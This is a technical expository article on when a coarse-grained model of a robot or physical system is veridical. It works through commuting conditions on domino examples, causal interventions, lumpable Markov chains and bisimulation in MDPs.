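# When a simplified model of a physical or embodied system is veridical

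## States, actions and simplified models

An agent that acts in the physical world reasons with a model that leaves out most of that world. For example, a robot arm with a camera might work on a row of dominoes. The arm can place a domino, remove one, or push one and wait for the row to fall, and its control program has to predict the effects of each action to choose among them. A complete physical description of the table is impractical, so the program uses a much coarser model. Such a simplified model is veridical, roughly, if it correctly predicts the effects of the agent's actions despite what it omits. Cohen (2022), in *Towards a Grounded Theory of Causation for Embodied AI*, used this robot example to turn the rough idea into a mathematical condition, which is defined in terms of states, actions and causes.

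### Micro-states and model states

A micro-state describes the system at one moment in as much detail as the underlying dynamics require. For the robot, it includes the position, tilt and velocity of every domino, the friction of the table and the angles of the arm's joints. It also includes the contents of the control program's memory, since these affect what the arm does next. S is the set of all micro-states.

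A model state is the coarser description that the simplified model uses, and Z is the set of model states. For a row of five dominoes, a model state could be a list of four yes-or-no entries, one for each domino except the last, recording whether the next domino is within its reach. Z then has sixteen members, while S has infinitely many.

The coarse-graining map φ is a function from S to Z that assigns each micro-state s a model state φ(s). Here φ(s) depends only on whether each of the four gaps exceeds the height of a domino. Shifting a piece by a millimetre usually leaves φ(s) unchanged, but can change it if a gap was already close to that height.

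The map φ applies to the physical state of the table, not to the camera image. As Cohen points out, a domino hidden from view still has a definite physical state. So φ(s) has a definite value even when the robot cannot work it out, and whether a model is correct does not depend on whether the agent can see enough to use it.

An action a changes the micro-state. Its true effect is a function T_a from S to S, and the model represents the same action as a function F_a from Z to Z. If a is "take away the last domino", F_a changes the fourth entry of the list to "no" and leaves the other three as they were. T_a also includes the arm swinging across, the gripper closing, the table shaking a little and the remaining pieces shifting by a fraction of a millimetre. Doing a and then b takes the system from s to T_b(T_a(s)) and the model from z to F_b(F_a(z)).

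Cohen adds a process that runs after the agent finishes acting. Here, the process is to push a chosen domino and wait. It turns a state into an outcome, such as which dominoes end up flat. Given the list "yes, yes, no, yes" and a push on the first domino, the model predicts that three dominoes will fall.

### Dynamics and the Markov property

Dynamics are deterministic if the same state and action always lead to the same next state, and random if the state and action determine only the probabilities of the possible next states. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) describes a small example with random dynamics, in which an agent moves between the cells of a grid. When the agent tries to move up, it succeeds with probability 2/3 and moves in each of the other three directions with probability 1/9.

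Writing T_a as a function seems to rule out worlds where actions have random results. Cohen avoids this by assuming that all randomness comes from what the agent fails to observe. If the gripper drops one domino in twenty, for example, some detail of the micro-state, such as a trace of grease, determines which one. An agent that doesn't know this detail puts a probability distribution over micro-states, and applying T_a to that distribution gives the probabilities of the results. This assumption is a modelling convention, and a reader who thinks nature is fundamentally random can instead treat T_a(s) as a distribution over next states.

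The Markov property holds if, given the present state and the action, knowing the earlier history would not improve a prediction of the next state. A still photograph of the dominoes lacks this property. If it shows a piece slightly tilted, that piece could be falling or rocking back upright, depending on its velocity, which an earlier photograph would help to reveal. Once the description includes velocities, the earlier photograph is redundant. Micro-states have the Markov property by definition, but model states may not.

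Most work on learning agents sets its problems up as Markov decision processes (MDPs). In the notation of Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, an MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, rewards, transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a) and a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1. The agent's goal is a high expected value of the discounted sum

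R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the reward after one step, R₂ the reward after two, and so on. What the agent looks for is a policy: a rule that turns what it observes into actions, which for a robot means motor commands.

### A policy as one long action

At the finest grain, the robot's actions are motor commands, sent many times a second. No single command does anything a person would describe in terms of dominoes. "Take away the last domino" is a policy that issues hundreds of these commands and corrects them as the camera image changes, and a useful model has to treat the whole sequence as one action.

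Sutton and colleagues showed that a model can treat a whole course of behavior as a single action. They defined an option as a policy together with a set of states in which the agent may start it and a condition, possibly probabilistic, that determines when it stops. In the option of opening a door, for example, the agent reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it. It may start only where there is a door, and it stops when the door is open. In their first theorem, they proved that an MDP with any fixed set of options is a semi-Markov decision process, in which actions take varying amounts of time. This holds because the probabilities of where an option ends, when it ends and how much reward it collects on the way depend only on the option and the state in which it began. A model that predicts only from the start of one option to the start of the next can therefore omit the motor commands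 in between.

Cohen constructs the same kind of object by composing two functions. The first takes the state of the environment and a motor command, and returns a new state and an observation. The second, the policy, takes the observation and the agent's memory, and returns the next command and an updated memory. Together they advance the whole system by one step, and repeating that step until the policy stops gives a single function from S to S, the T_a of that policy. The micro-state has to include memory because the same policy, run on the same dominoes, will leave them arranged differently if the memory holds an instruction to push the third domino instead of the fifth. Cohen also assumes, for simplicity, that the agent can perform every action in every state, so no starting set is needed.

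Long actions reduce the computation needed for planning. Sutton and colleagues used a grid of four rooms and eight long actions, called options, that each lead from a room to one of its exits. When the goal was at an exit, two passes of a standard planning method gave every cell an accurate value, because each pass advanced the calculation by a whole room, compared with one cell when planning with single steps. Klissarov and colleagues mention that long actions can also improve accuracy, because a model of them covers the same stretch of time in fewer applications, so its errors have fewer chances to accumulate. But when Sutton and colleagues moved the goal to the middle of a room, the exit options alone could never reach it. Restricting an agent to long actions therefore limits what it can do as well as what it must consider. A policy can also be a good long action without counting as an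 intervention.

### Observing a value and setting it

"Intervention" is a term from causal modelling, whose basic object is the structural causal model (SCM). *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) gives the standard definition. An SCM has background variables, whose values come from outside the model with some probability distribution, and internal variables, each with an equation that computes it from its direct causes and from background variables. An intervention replaces the equation of one or more variables, for example with a fixed value, and leaves all other equations unchanged. Setting X to the value x is usually written do(X = x).

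The first example has three variables, which are a patient's age U, a treatment X and recovery Y. Age is rescaled so that it is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The physician gives treatment 1 to every patient with U below 0.8 and treatment 0 to the older ones. The equation for recovery contains an adjustable coefficient. When it is 0.2, a patient on treatment 0 recovers if U is below 0.4, and a patient on treatment 1 recovers only if U is below 0.2. Treatment 0 is therefore never worse, and patients with U between 0.2 and 0.4 recover only if they receive it.

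Someone who has the clinic's records but doesn't know the patients' ages would see recovery rates of 0 for treatment 0 and 0.25 for treatment 1, which make the worse treatment look better. Everyone who received treatment 0 had an age of 0.8 or above, so none of them recovered. Those who received treatment 1 had ages from 0 to 0.8, and the quarter of them below 0.2 recovered. Finding out what the treatments do requires replacing the physician's rule and setting X directly. Setting X = 0 for everybody gives a recovery rate of 40 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for X = 1.

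The records are correct, and a larger sample would show the same two rates. Observing X = 0 selects the cases in which X came out as 0, which gives information about what caused that value. Setting X to 0 overrides those causes. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) contains the smallest possible case, in which X and Y are both copies of a hidden U. Observing X = 1 makes Y = 1 certain, but setting X to 1 has no effect on Y. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a theorem published by Bareinboim and others in 2022 that, for almost all SCMs, observational data do not fully determine the effects of interventions.

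The difference between observing an action and setting it also matters in MDPs, although the word "action" suggests otherwise. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a shop whose manager decides each day whether to reorder stock, while a hidden factor influences both the decision and the day's profit. On days when the stock is empty and the manager is seen not to reorder, the chance of a profit is 0.1. If a program instead sets the decision to "do not reorder" on days with empty stock, the chance is 0.82. Either number could appear in a table of expected rewards for the same state and action, and the table's form wouldn't show whether the action was observed or set. T_a and F_a always concern setting, because they describe what follows when the agent itself runs the policy a, regardless of what usually causes such movements.

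### Three senses of "accurate"

Suppose a robot learns from recordings of a careful operator who pushes a row of dominoes only after checking every gap. In the recordings, a push always brings down the whole row. A model that has learned this regularity accurately predicts what someone watching the operator will see, but it becomes unreliable when the robot pushes a row that nobody has checked. Predicting the effects of the agent's own actions is a different and usually more demanding kind of accuracy. People also call a model accurate in a third sense, when an agent that relies on it decides well.

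Researchers who build world models have recently made much the same distinctions. These models are usually learned, and they predict how an agent's environment changes in response to its actions. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, distinguish the probability of future observations given the history so far from their probability given that history and do(actions), and argue that decisions need the latter. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, classify models as plausible, controllable or actionable. A plausible model preserves the structure that matters for the task, a controllable model also predicts how interventions change that structure, and an actionable model makes predictions that measurably improve what the agent does.

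Experiments give these distinctions some support. *World-in-World* (2025) reports tests of world models in four environments where an agent acted on their predictions. Good-looking predictions did not guarantee success at the task, and controllability mattered more. The gap between prediction and control predates video models. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) named the problem that arises when engineers train a model to assign high likelihood to observed data and then use it to earn reward, since doing well at the first does not guarantee doing well at the second.

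A simplified model is veridical if it is accurate about the effects of the agent's actions. For every action a in a stated set, acting in the world and then simplifying must give the same model state as simplifying first and then acting in the model, or φ(T_a(s)) = F_a(φ(s)). The predicted outcomes must also match the real ones.

Wang and colleagues order their three levels so that each includes the one below. This ordering is too simple for judging actual models, because a model can support good decisions or predict effects correctly without doing both. A model that records only the number of dominoes on the table correctly predicts how every placement or removal changes that number, but it doesn't help in choosing which domino to push. Another model might overestimate by a tenth how far each push will carry and still rank the pushes correctly, so a robot using it to produce the longest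 fall would choose as well as it would with an exact model.

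## Veridicality as agreement between acting and simplifying

Cohen compares a simplified model with the world by representing both as action models. An action model consists of a set of states, a set of outcomes, a collection of basic actions (including doing nothing), and the process that runs after an action.

For a row of three dominoes, the complete action model has the micro-states S and the true effects T_a. Its process, written P here, is again a push on the first domino, and the physical result belongs to a set W. The simplified action model has the model states Z and the functions F_a. Its process Q takes a model state to a member of a set Y of model outcomes, such as lists of which dominoes lie flat.

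Cohen separates the process from the actions because the agent neither intervenes nor observes while the process runs. The agent can influence the outcome only through what it did beforehand, as when a doctor gives a treatment and the patient's body then responds to it. To keep the setup simple, Cohen leaves out cases where the agent wants to act partway through.

The outcome of an action a is P(T_a(s)), which depends on the starting micro-state s. A barrier in the first gap of a closely spaced row reduces the number of fallen dominoes from three to one, but it makes no difference if the first gap was already too wide. Because the outcome is a function of s, we can also ask what would have happened without the barrier, by keeping s fixed and comparing P(T_a(s)) with P(s).

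### The two conditions

Two maps connect the action models: the coarse-graining map φ and a second map, ψ, which takes physical outcomes in W to model outcomes in Y. The simplified model is veridical for a set of actions if, for every micro-state s and every action a in the set,

φ(T_a(s)) = F_a(φ(s))

ψ(P(s)) = Q(φ(s))

The upper equation is the requirement already given for actions, known as the commuting condition. The lower equation, the outcome condition, is its counterpart for the process: running it in the world and then simplifying the result agrees with the model's prediction. Together they guarantee correct predictions about actions, because

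ψ(P(T_a(s))) = Q(φ(T_a(s))) = Q(F_a(φ(s)))

where the first step applies the outcome condition to the micro-state T_a(s) and the second applies the commuting condition.

A model can satisfy one condition and fail the other. Suppose the dominoes are 50 mm tall and the model predicts that a fall will cross any gap under 50 mm. By Pythagoras, a thin domino falling across a 49 mm gap touches its neighbour only about 10 mm above the table, where it may push the neighbour along instead of tipping it. The model could then track every change in the gaps correctly and still predict the wrong number of fallen dominoes. In what follows, a fall crosses a gap exactly when the gap is under 50 mm and contains no barrier.

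Cohen expresses both conditions at once by requiring φ and ψ to form a natural transformation. The term comes from category theory, which studies how structures and processes compose. Both models fill in the same diagram, which has two points, "state" and "outcome", a loop at "state" for each action, and an arrow from "state" to "outcome" for the process. The complete action model fills it in with S, W, T_a and P, and the simplified one with Z, Y, F_a and Q. A natural transformation assigns one translating map to each point, such that following any arrow and then translating gives the same result as translating and then following the arrow. Because each point has only one map, an engineer can't use one φ to model barriers and another to model moving the dominoes.

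Other researchers have since defined abstraction between causal models in the same way. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) does so with a natural transformation from the detailed model to the simplified one. In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) extend the idea from actions to any set of questions people use a model to answer, and call the resulting equation "the fundamental rule of abstraction".

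### Sequences of actions

An agent that plans will usually chain several actions together, and there are infinitely many chains. Fortunately, it is enough to check the basic actions. Suppose the commuting condition holds for a and for b. Then

φ(T_b(T_a(s))) = F_b(φ(T_a(s))) = F_b(F_a(φ(s)))

The first equality follows from the condition for b, applied to the micro-state T_a(s), and the second from the condition for a, applied to s. Repeating the argument extends the result to sequences of any length, and the outcome condition then makes the prediction at the end of the sequence correct.

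The proof requires the condition for b to hold at whatever micro-state a leaves behind. If an engineer tests each action only on freshly arranged rows, the tests don't establish this, because b might fail the condition on the slightly disturbed row that a produces.

The result also covers plans that branch on the model state. If a plan is to do a when the model state is z and b otherwise, then φ(s) determines which action the agent takes, and the condition for that action determines the next model state. A plan that branches on something φ omits, such as the color of a domino, can take two rows with the same model state to different model states, in which case no function on Z can represent the plan's effect.

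### When a suitable F_a exists

An engineer usually chooses φ first and then looks for an F_a that works. One exists exactly when any two micro-states that share a model state still share one after the action, that is, when φ(s) = φ(s′) implies φ(T_a(s)) = φ(T_a(s′)).

Suppose some F_a satisfies the commuting condition and φ(s) = φ(s′). Then φ(T_a(s)) = F_a(φ(s)) = F_a(φ(s′)) = φ(T_a(s′)), so the two micro-states still share a model state after a. For the converse, suppose micro-states that share a model state always share one after a. For each model state z, choose any micro-state s with φ(s) = z and define F_a(z) as φ(T_a(s)). Any other choice of s gives the same value, so F_a is well defined, and it satisfies the commuting condition by construction.

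If every model state corresponds to at least one micro-state, as Cohen assumes, this is also the only F_a that works, so φ and the actions determine it completely. By the same argument, a suitable Q for the outcome condition exists exactly when micro-states that share a model state lead to outcomes that ψ does not distinguish.

A model can therefore fail in two ways. Its F_a may be wrong although a correct one exists, which more data or better training can fix. Or φ may merge micro-states that the action separates, so no F_a is correct and only a different φ will help. One such pair of micro-states proves the second kind of failure, but ruling it out requires an argument about all micro-states.

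### Three dominoes and a barrier

The model keeps one entry per gap, "yes" if a falling domino knocks over the next one across it and "no" if it doesn't. A loose row of three dominoes with two 45 mm gaps and a tight row with two 20 mm gaps both have the model state (yes, yes), and in both, pushing the first domino brings down all three.

Now the robot moves the middle domino 10 mm away from the first. The loose row's gaps become 55 mm and 35 mm, so its model state becomes (no, yes). The tight row's gaps become 30 mm and 10 mm, so its model state remains (yes, yes). The two rows had the same model state before the action but have different ones after it, so no F_a satisfies the commuting condition. Any prediction the model makes from (yes, yes) is wrong about at least one of the rows. A push now topples one domino in the loose row and three in the tight row.

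By contrast, placing a barrier in the first gap makes the first entry "no" whatever the gap's width, and leaves the second entry unchanged. The function F_a(z₁, z₂) = (no, z₂) therefore satisfies the condition for every micro-state, even though the model omits the gap's width. This assumes that the arm places the barrier without disturbing the dominoes.

Removing the barrier makes the width of the gap matter again. Behind a barrier, 30 mm and 60 mm gaps both count as "no", but once the barrier is gone, the first becomes "yes" and the second stays "no". So the two-entry model is veridical for placing barriers, but not when the robot can also remove them. Recording the barrier separately from the width of the gap fixes this.

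A finer φ can also accommodate the 10 mm move. For example, the model could record which 10 mm band each gap falls into (0–10, 10–20 and so on). Moving the middle domino by exactly 10 mm then shifts the first gap up one band and the second down one band, assuming the policy leaves the domino where it is when the second gap is under 10 mm. The loose row's gaps both start in the 40–50 band and end in the 50–60 and 30–40 bands, and the same happens to every other row that starts in those bands. If the robot can also make 4 mm moves, and can make both kinds of move in either direction, the bands have to shrink to 2 mm, because combinations of 10 and 4 produce every even number.

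Even the 10 mm bands fail if the robot can remove the middle domino. If each domino is 8 mm thick, gaps of 12 mm and 22 mm become a single gap of 42 mm, while gaps of 19 mm and 29 mm, which lie in the same bands as the first pair, become one of 56 mm, which lies in a different band from 42 mm. A model that keeps the exact widths handles this action too and is still much simpler than the micro-state, since it omits friction, the arm's joints and everything else on the table.

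A claim that a model is veridical is therefore incomplete unless it names a set of actions. Adding actions to the set can make a veridical model fail, but it can't fix a model that already fails. The claim also depends on S, which Cohen takes to be the configurations where the model is meant to apply. An engineer can sometimes make a failing model veridical by narrowing S, but only to a set that the actions never leave. For example, restricting the two-entry model to rows with a first gap under 40 mm isn't enough to make the 10 mm move safe. One move can't push that gap past 50 mm, but it can take a row out of the restricted set, and a second move may then make the prediction wrong.

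### Models that keep too little or too much

The commuting condition alone is easy to satisfy. If Z has only one state, φ sends every micro-state to it and every F_a leaves it unchanged, so both sides of the equation equal that state whatever the robot does.

The outcome condition usually excludes the single-state model. With only one model state, Q can return only one prediction, which is sometimes wrong if ψ distinguishes two outcomes that both occur. But if ψ also maps all outcomes to one value, the single-state model satisfies both conditions and is useless. A complete copy of the world, in which φ leaves every micro-state unchanged, also satisfies both conditions.

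The conditions determine whether a model is correct, but not how much it should describe. That must depend on what the agent cares about, which ψ expresses. Once ψ and the actions are fixed, there is a coarsest veridical model. It merges two micro-states exactly when every sequence of actions, including the empty one, leads from both to outcomes that ψ doesn't distinguish. Merged micro-states stay merged after any action. If some later sequence led them to outcomes that ψ distinguishes, then the action followed by that sequence would too, and they wouldn't have been merged. No veridical model can merge more micro-states, because it would make the same prediction for two that lead to outcomes ψ distinguishes.

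The single-state model is a practical problem for engineers who train φ as a neural network. In *Plannable Approximations to MDP Homomorphisms*, van der Pol, Kipf and colleagues (2020) trained φ and F_a together to reduce the distance between the two sides of the commuting condition. They note that the network can bring this distance to zero by mapping every state to the same point. Training the model to predict rewards as well can prevent this collapse, much as an informative ψ does, but may not be enough when rewards are rare. Many earlier systems had the network reconstruct its input image, but van der Pol and colleagues instead added a penalty for predicting a next state too close to other states picked at random from the same run.

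They prove that in deterministic environments, with training data that covers every state and action, a model whose training error goes to zero satisfies the exact conditions. They also note that the error won't quite reach zero in practice, because a randomly picked state is sometimes the correct next state, and the penalty then pushes the prediction away from it.

The opposite problem is conditions so strict that hardly any simplification meets them. Ravindran and Barto, in *SMDP Homomorphisms*, found that this happens frequently when the model has to cover a whole task. In their example, an agent in a grid with five rooms must collect an object from each room and then reach a central corridor. No simplified model of the whole task satisfies their conditions. But if the states and the goal are restricted so that the agent only has to pick up the object and leave the room, one model serves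 all five rooms.

Both conditions also take φ and ψ as given, and a sufficiently contrived φ can make a poor model pass.

### Combinations that cannot occur

A model's outcome often consists of several variables, and some combinations of their values may be physically impossible. Three dominoes, each upright or flat, have eight combinations. If the process always topples the first domino towards the others, only three can occur: the first domino flat, the first two flat, or all three flat. Cohen also gives the examples of two dominoes in the same place and a gas whose temperature, pressure and volume violate the gas law.

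Knowing the set of possible outcomes is useful. Acting before the process runs can remove outcomes from this set but cannot add any, because every P(T_a(s)) is the result of running the process from some micro-state and so was already possible. After the robot places a barrier in the first gap, only one of the three outcomes remains.

If every model state z is possible, meaning that z = φ(s) for some micro-state s, then a veridical model never predicts an impossible outcome, because Q(z) equals ψ(P(s)), which describes something that can happen. A learned model may also have model states that match no micro-state, and neither condition constrains F_a or Q at those states. This is harmless for an agent that plans forward from its present situation, because the commuting condition ensures that F_a maps each possible model state to another possible one. But an agent that works backwards from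 a desired combination of values could choose a combination that no action can bring about.

Cohen applies this to methods that learn variables from data. Some of these methods try to fill the space of representations densely, and researchers often judge the result by recombining values from different examples. This works for a hairstyle from one photograph and a facial expression from another, because a face can have any combination of the two, but it fails for the positions of dominoes, because mixing two photographs can put two pieces in the same spot.

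The difficulty is sharper for structural causal models, since an intervention may set any combination of variables. Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock (2023), in *Causal Models with Constraints*, give the example of a model with variables for LDL cholesterol, HDL cholesterol and their total. The standard rules allow someone to set these to 120, 70 and 180, although the parts add up to 190. To prevent this, they add a set of permitted combinations to the model and consider only solutions in that set.

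They illustrate the consequences with a model that records one temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit and predicts heatstroke at 40 °C or above. The background conditions fix the Celsius value at 35. Setting the Fahrenheit value to 104, which is 40 °C, then leaves no permitted solution, so any claim about what follows is true only because no case contradicts it. The model gives the sensible answer, heatstroke, only if the user also disconnects the Celsius variable from its equation.

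In Cohen's framework, a real action can't produce an impossible combination, because T_a always leads to a micro-state, and a micro-state has one temperature, whatever units the model uses. This guarantee requires a T_a for every action, and for some actions it is unclear what T_a should be.

### Actions that nobody can perform

People can reason about what would happen to the tides if the moon disappeared, although nobody can remove it. Cohen allows a model to include such "virtual" actions but says it is not clear which ones to admit, and suggests that perhaps only physically possible ones are of interest. Virtual actions are a problem for the definition because T_a comes from running a policy. Without a policy, the commuting condition has no left side to compare with F_a.

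The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* discusses the same case and notes that there may be no physical process that changes the moon's pull without affecting the tides in some other way. If another massive body moved the moon, for instance, that body's own gravity would also affect the tides. On a strict view, it is therefore improper to ask what such a change would do. The philosopher James Woodward is more permissive. He accepts the question as long as a well-founded theory can answer it reliably, as Newtonian mechanics can.

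The definition fits the permissive view if we let S include micro-states without a moon and define T_a as the function that deletes the moon and leaves everything else in place. P then gives the tides according to physical law, and each condition is either true or false even though no policy carries out the action. This seems the better choice for a model meant to support reasoning as well as control, but T_a has to be specified explicitly, because "remove the moon" could also mean a process that scatters debris over the Earth.

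The evidence for such a model has to be indirect. *On the Interpretation of do(x)* (Pearl, 2019) explains how to test claims about variables that experimenters cannot set directly, such as cholesterol level. Suppose a diet affects life expectancy only through cholesterol. If cholesterol had no effect on life expectancy, the diet would have none either. A trial in which the diet lengthened lives would therefore refute the claim that cholesterol has no effect.

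Pearl also discusses actions that an agent could perform but has never tried. An agent can learn the effects of the actions it tried in training by trial and error, but it needs a causal model to predict the effects of others. The definition applies to untried actions too, because the policy and the physics determine T_a whether or not anyone runs the policy. A model can therefore be veridical for an action that nobody has tested, although we can be less confident that it is.

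### How new the definition was

Cohen claims to give the first precise definition of what it means for a causal model to be veridical. Cohen argues that existing causal frameworks contain nothing that corresponds to T_a, an action on the micro-states themselves, so people using those frameworks can say only in ordinary language whether a model is true to the world.

The commuting condition is much older. Ravindran and Barto trace the version for deterministic systems to a 1966 book on automata by Hartmanis and Stearns. Their 2003 version covers random dynamics and actions of varying duration, including policies that run until they stop. They call the simplified system a "valid model" of the original with respect to the aspects it preserves, which is close to what Cohen means by veridical. In 2020, van der Pol and colleagues wrote the deterministic equation for learned models, with rewards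 in place of outcomes. Researchers call these maps MDP homomorphisms, and *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still relies on them. Cohen cites neither Ravindran and Barto nor the paper by van der Pol and colleagues.

Causal modelling also came close to this idea. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) explicitly relates each intervention in a simplified model to interventions in a more detailed one. But the detailed model is also a causal model, whose variables and interventions somebody has already chosen, and those interventions may not match anything an agent can physically do.

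The claim to priority therefore holds only narrowly. The equation was already used in reinforcement learning, where it had been applied to policies. Cohen brought it into causal modelling and used transformations of the physical state on the detailed side, instead of the second causal model used in earlier work.

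## When a coarse-grained state has dynamics of its own

The commuting condition, as stated so far, assumes that a micro-state and an action determine the next micro-state. But people often use random dynamics to describe systems, and many systems change without anyone acting on them, as when a gas spreads or a ball cools. A simplified model of such a system can have dynamics of its own if its present state determines the probabilities of its next state.

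### Lumpable chains

The standard results concern Markov chains, which are random processes with the Markov property and, here, finitely many states. Let p(s′ | s) be the probability that the system moves from micro-state s to micro-state s′ in one step. The map φ groups the micro-states into blocks, one for each model state. A chain is lumpable for these blocks if, for any two blocks A and B, every micro-state in A has the same total probability of moving into B:

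Σ p(s′ | s), summed over all s′ in B, = F(A, B) for every s in A

The numbers F(A, B) are then the transition probabilities of the simplified chain. This is the commuting condition applied to probability distributions instead of single states. Kemeny and Snell published this condition in a 1960 textbook. By their theorem, which *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) restates, the grouped process is Markov for every starting distribution if and only if the condition holds.

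The random form is easier to satisfy than the deterministic one. For example, the gripper drops one domino in twenty because of a trace of grease. If the micro-state includes the grease, two micro-states with the same row of dominoes can lead to different model states, so no F_a works unless φ records the grease too. If the micro-state leaves out the grease and the drop is random in the dynamics, every row has the same one-in-twenty chance and the condition can hold. But that chance depends on how greasy the gripper usually is, so the model becomes wrong once someone cleans the gripper.

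### Four states in two blocks

The following chain has four states, which φ groups into the blocks {1,2} and {3,4}. The last two columns give the total probability of moving into each block.

| From | to 1 | to 2 | to 3 | to 4 | into {1,2} | into {3,4} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
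| 4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

States 1 and 2 have different individual transition probabilities, but their block totals agree, and so do those of states 3 and 4. The chain is therefore lumpable, and the simplified chain has the rows (0.8, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.6). Its predictions are also correct over longer periods. Whether the system starts in state 1 or state 2, the probability that it is in {1,2} two steps later is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72.

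If the second row is changed to (0, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3), state 2 stays in its block with probability 0.4, while state 1 still does so with probability 0.8. If w is the probability that a system in {1,2} is in state 1, the system's chance of staying in the block is 0.4 + 0.4w. The block alone doesn't determine w, so knowing the current block is no longer enough to predict the next one.

The value of w depends on how the system entered the block. A system that enters from state 3 is equally likely to land in state 1 or state 2, so it stays for another step with probability 0.6. One that enters from state 4 always lands in state 1 and stays with probability 0.8. While the system remains in the block, it can move from state 1 to state 2 but not back, so with each step w falls toward 0.25 and the probability of staying falls toward 0.5. A two-state chain fitted to a long record would give an average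 staying probability of about 0.6, which is too high for a system that has been in the block for many steps.

### Starting distributions and the search for blocks

A grouped process can also have the Markov property only because of how the system started. In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) describe a chain with the same two blocks. States 1 and 3 move to state 1 or 2 with equal probability, and states 2 and 4 move to state 3 or 4 with equal probability. If all four states are equally likely at the start, the sequence of blocks looks like tosses of a fair coin, even though anyone who knew the micro-state could predict the next block with certainty.

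A Markov chain is weakly lumpable if the grouped process is Markov for at least one starting distribution. It is strongly lumpable, which is Kemeny and Snell's condition, if this holds for every starting distribution. *Weak lumping of left-invariant random walks on left cosets of finite groups* (2024) treats strong lumping and exact lumping as opposite extremes of weak lumping. In exact lumping, the grouped process is Markov with a single distribution inside each block.

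An agent generally needs the strong form, because its actions can change the distribution inside a block. If it puts the coin-like system into state 1, the next block is certain to be {1,2}, and the fair-coin model is wrong. This error would not show up in data from the undisturbed system.

Lumpable groupings are the exception, and they are hard to find by trial and error because ten states have 115,975 possible groupings and twenty have more than fifty trillion. *A dual eigenvector condition for strong lumpability of Markov chains* (Nilsson Jacobi and Görnerup, 2007) offers a way to avoid testing them all. An eigenvector here is a list of numbers, one per state, whose expected value after one step is a fixed multiple of its present value. A chain is lumpable for a grouping into k blocks if it has k independent eigenvectors that are constant on every block. The original four-state chain has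 the eigenvectors (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −2, −2), with multiples 1 and 0.4. The repeated entries in the second identify the blocks {1,2} and {3,4}.

### Continuous time

A continuous-time Markov chain can change state at any moment, so it has transition rates instead of probabilities per step. The condition is then that all micro-states in a block have the same total rate of moving into any given other block.

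If the micro-state instead follows a differential equation ds/dt = f(s), the chain rule gives the rate of change of the model state z = φ(s) as Dφ(s)f(s), where Dφ is the derivative of φ. The model state has dynamics of its own if this rate depends on z alone:

Dφ(s)f(s) = g(φ(s)) for every micro-state s

For well-behaved g, solving dz/dt = g(z) over any length of time then gives the same result as solving the full system and applying φ at the end. Suppose two tanks each lose water at a rate of k times their contents. The total volume V obeys dV/dt = −kV, however the water is divided between them. If k differs between the tanks, dV/dt also depends on how the water is divided.

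### Adding actions and rewards

A model of an MDP has to predict rewards as well as transitions for every action. Givan, Dean and Greig (2003) gave the corresponding condition, bisimulation. Two states may share a block only if, for every action, they have the same expected reward and the same probability of moving into each block. The same blocks must therefore make the chain produced by repeating any one action lumpable. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) gives the example of a room with dirty dishes. A bisimulation can group states by where the dishes are and how dirty they are, and ignore the wallpaper.

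Bisimulation preserves the value of acting well, by induction on the number of steps left. With no steps left, every state is worth 0. With n steps left, the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards is

Qₙ(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(B | s, a) Vₙ₋₁(B), summed over all blocks B

where r(s, a) is the expected reward, p(B | s, a) the probability of moving into B and Vₙ₋₁(B) the best value obtainable from B with n − 1 steps left. Everything on the right is the same for all states in a block, so the left side is too. An agent can therefore plan in the small model, and the actions it finds will be optimal in the full MDP.

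The MDP homomorphisms of Ravindran and Barto also allow actions to be renamed, and the renaming may depend on the state. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) defines them using a map φ from states to model states and a map α from state-action pairs (s, a) to model actions. The reward for taking a in s must equal the model's reward for taking α(s, a) in φ(s), and the probability of moving into each block of states must equal the model's probability of moving to the corresponding model state. If α leaves every action unchanged, the definition reduces to bisimulation.

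Renaming actions allows a model to merge symmetric states that a bisimulation must keep separate. For example, a row of four dominoes might have a first gap too wide to cross, while its mirror image has a last gap too wide to cross. If the reward is the number of dominoes that fall, pushing the left-hand domino inwards earns one in the first row and three in the second, so a bisimulation cannot merge the rows. A homomorphism can, by matching "push the left end" in one row with "push the right end" in the other. It still preserves optimal values, but the robot can't carry out the model's plan without knowing which way round the real row is, and φ omits that information.

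For some hierarchical planning, even this condition is stricter than necessary. *Realizable Abstractions* (2025) defines a looser relation between an MDP and a simplified one. It proves that every homomorphism satisfies this relation and gives an example of two models that satisfy it with no homomorphism between them.

Li, Walsh and Littman ordered these ideas in 2006 into five classes of state abstraction, which *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* lists. The strictest, model-irrelevance, preserves the rewards and the one-step transition probabilities between blocks, and it coincides with bisimulation. The other four preserve values or choices of action, each keeping less than the one before, down to a grouping that keeps only the best action in each state. Only model-irrelevance guarantees that the next model state can be predicted from the current one.

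### Memory and lost detail

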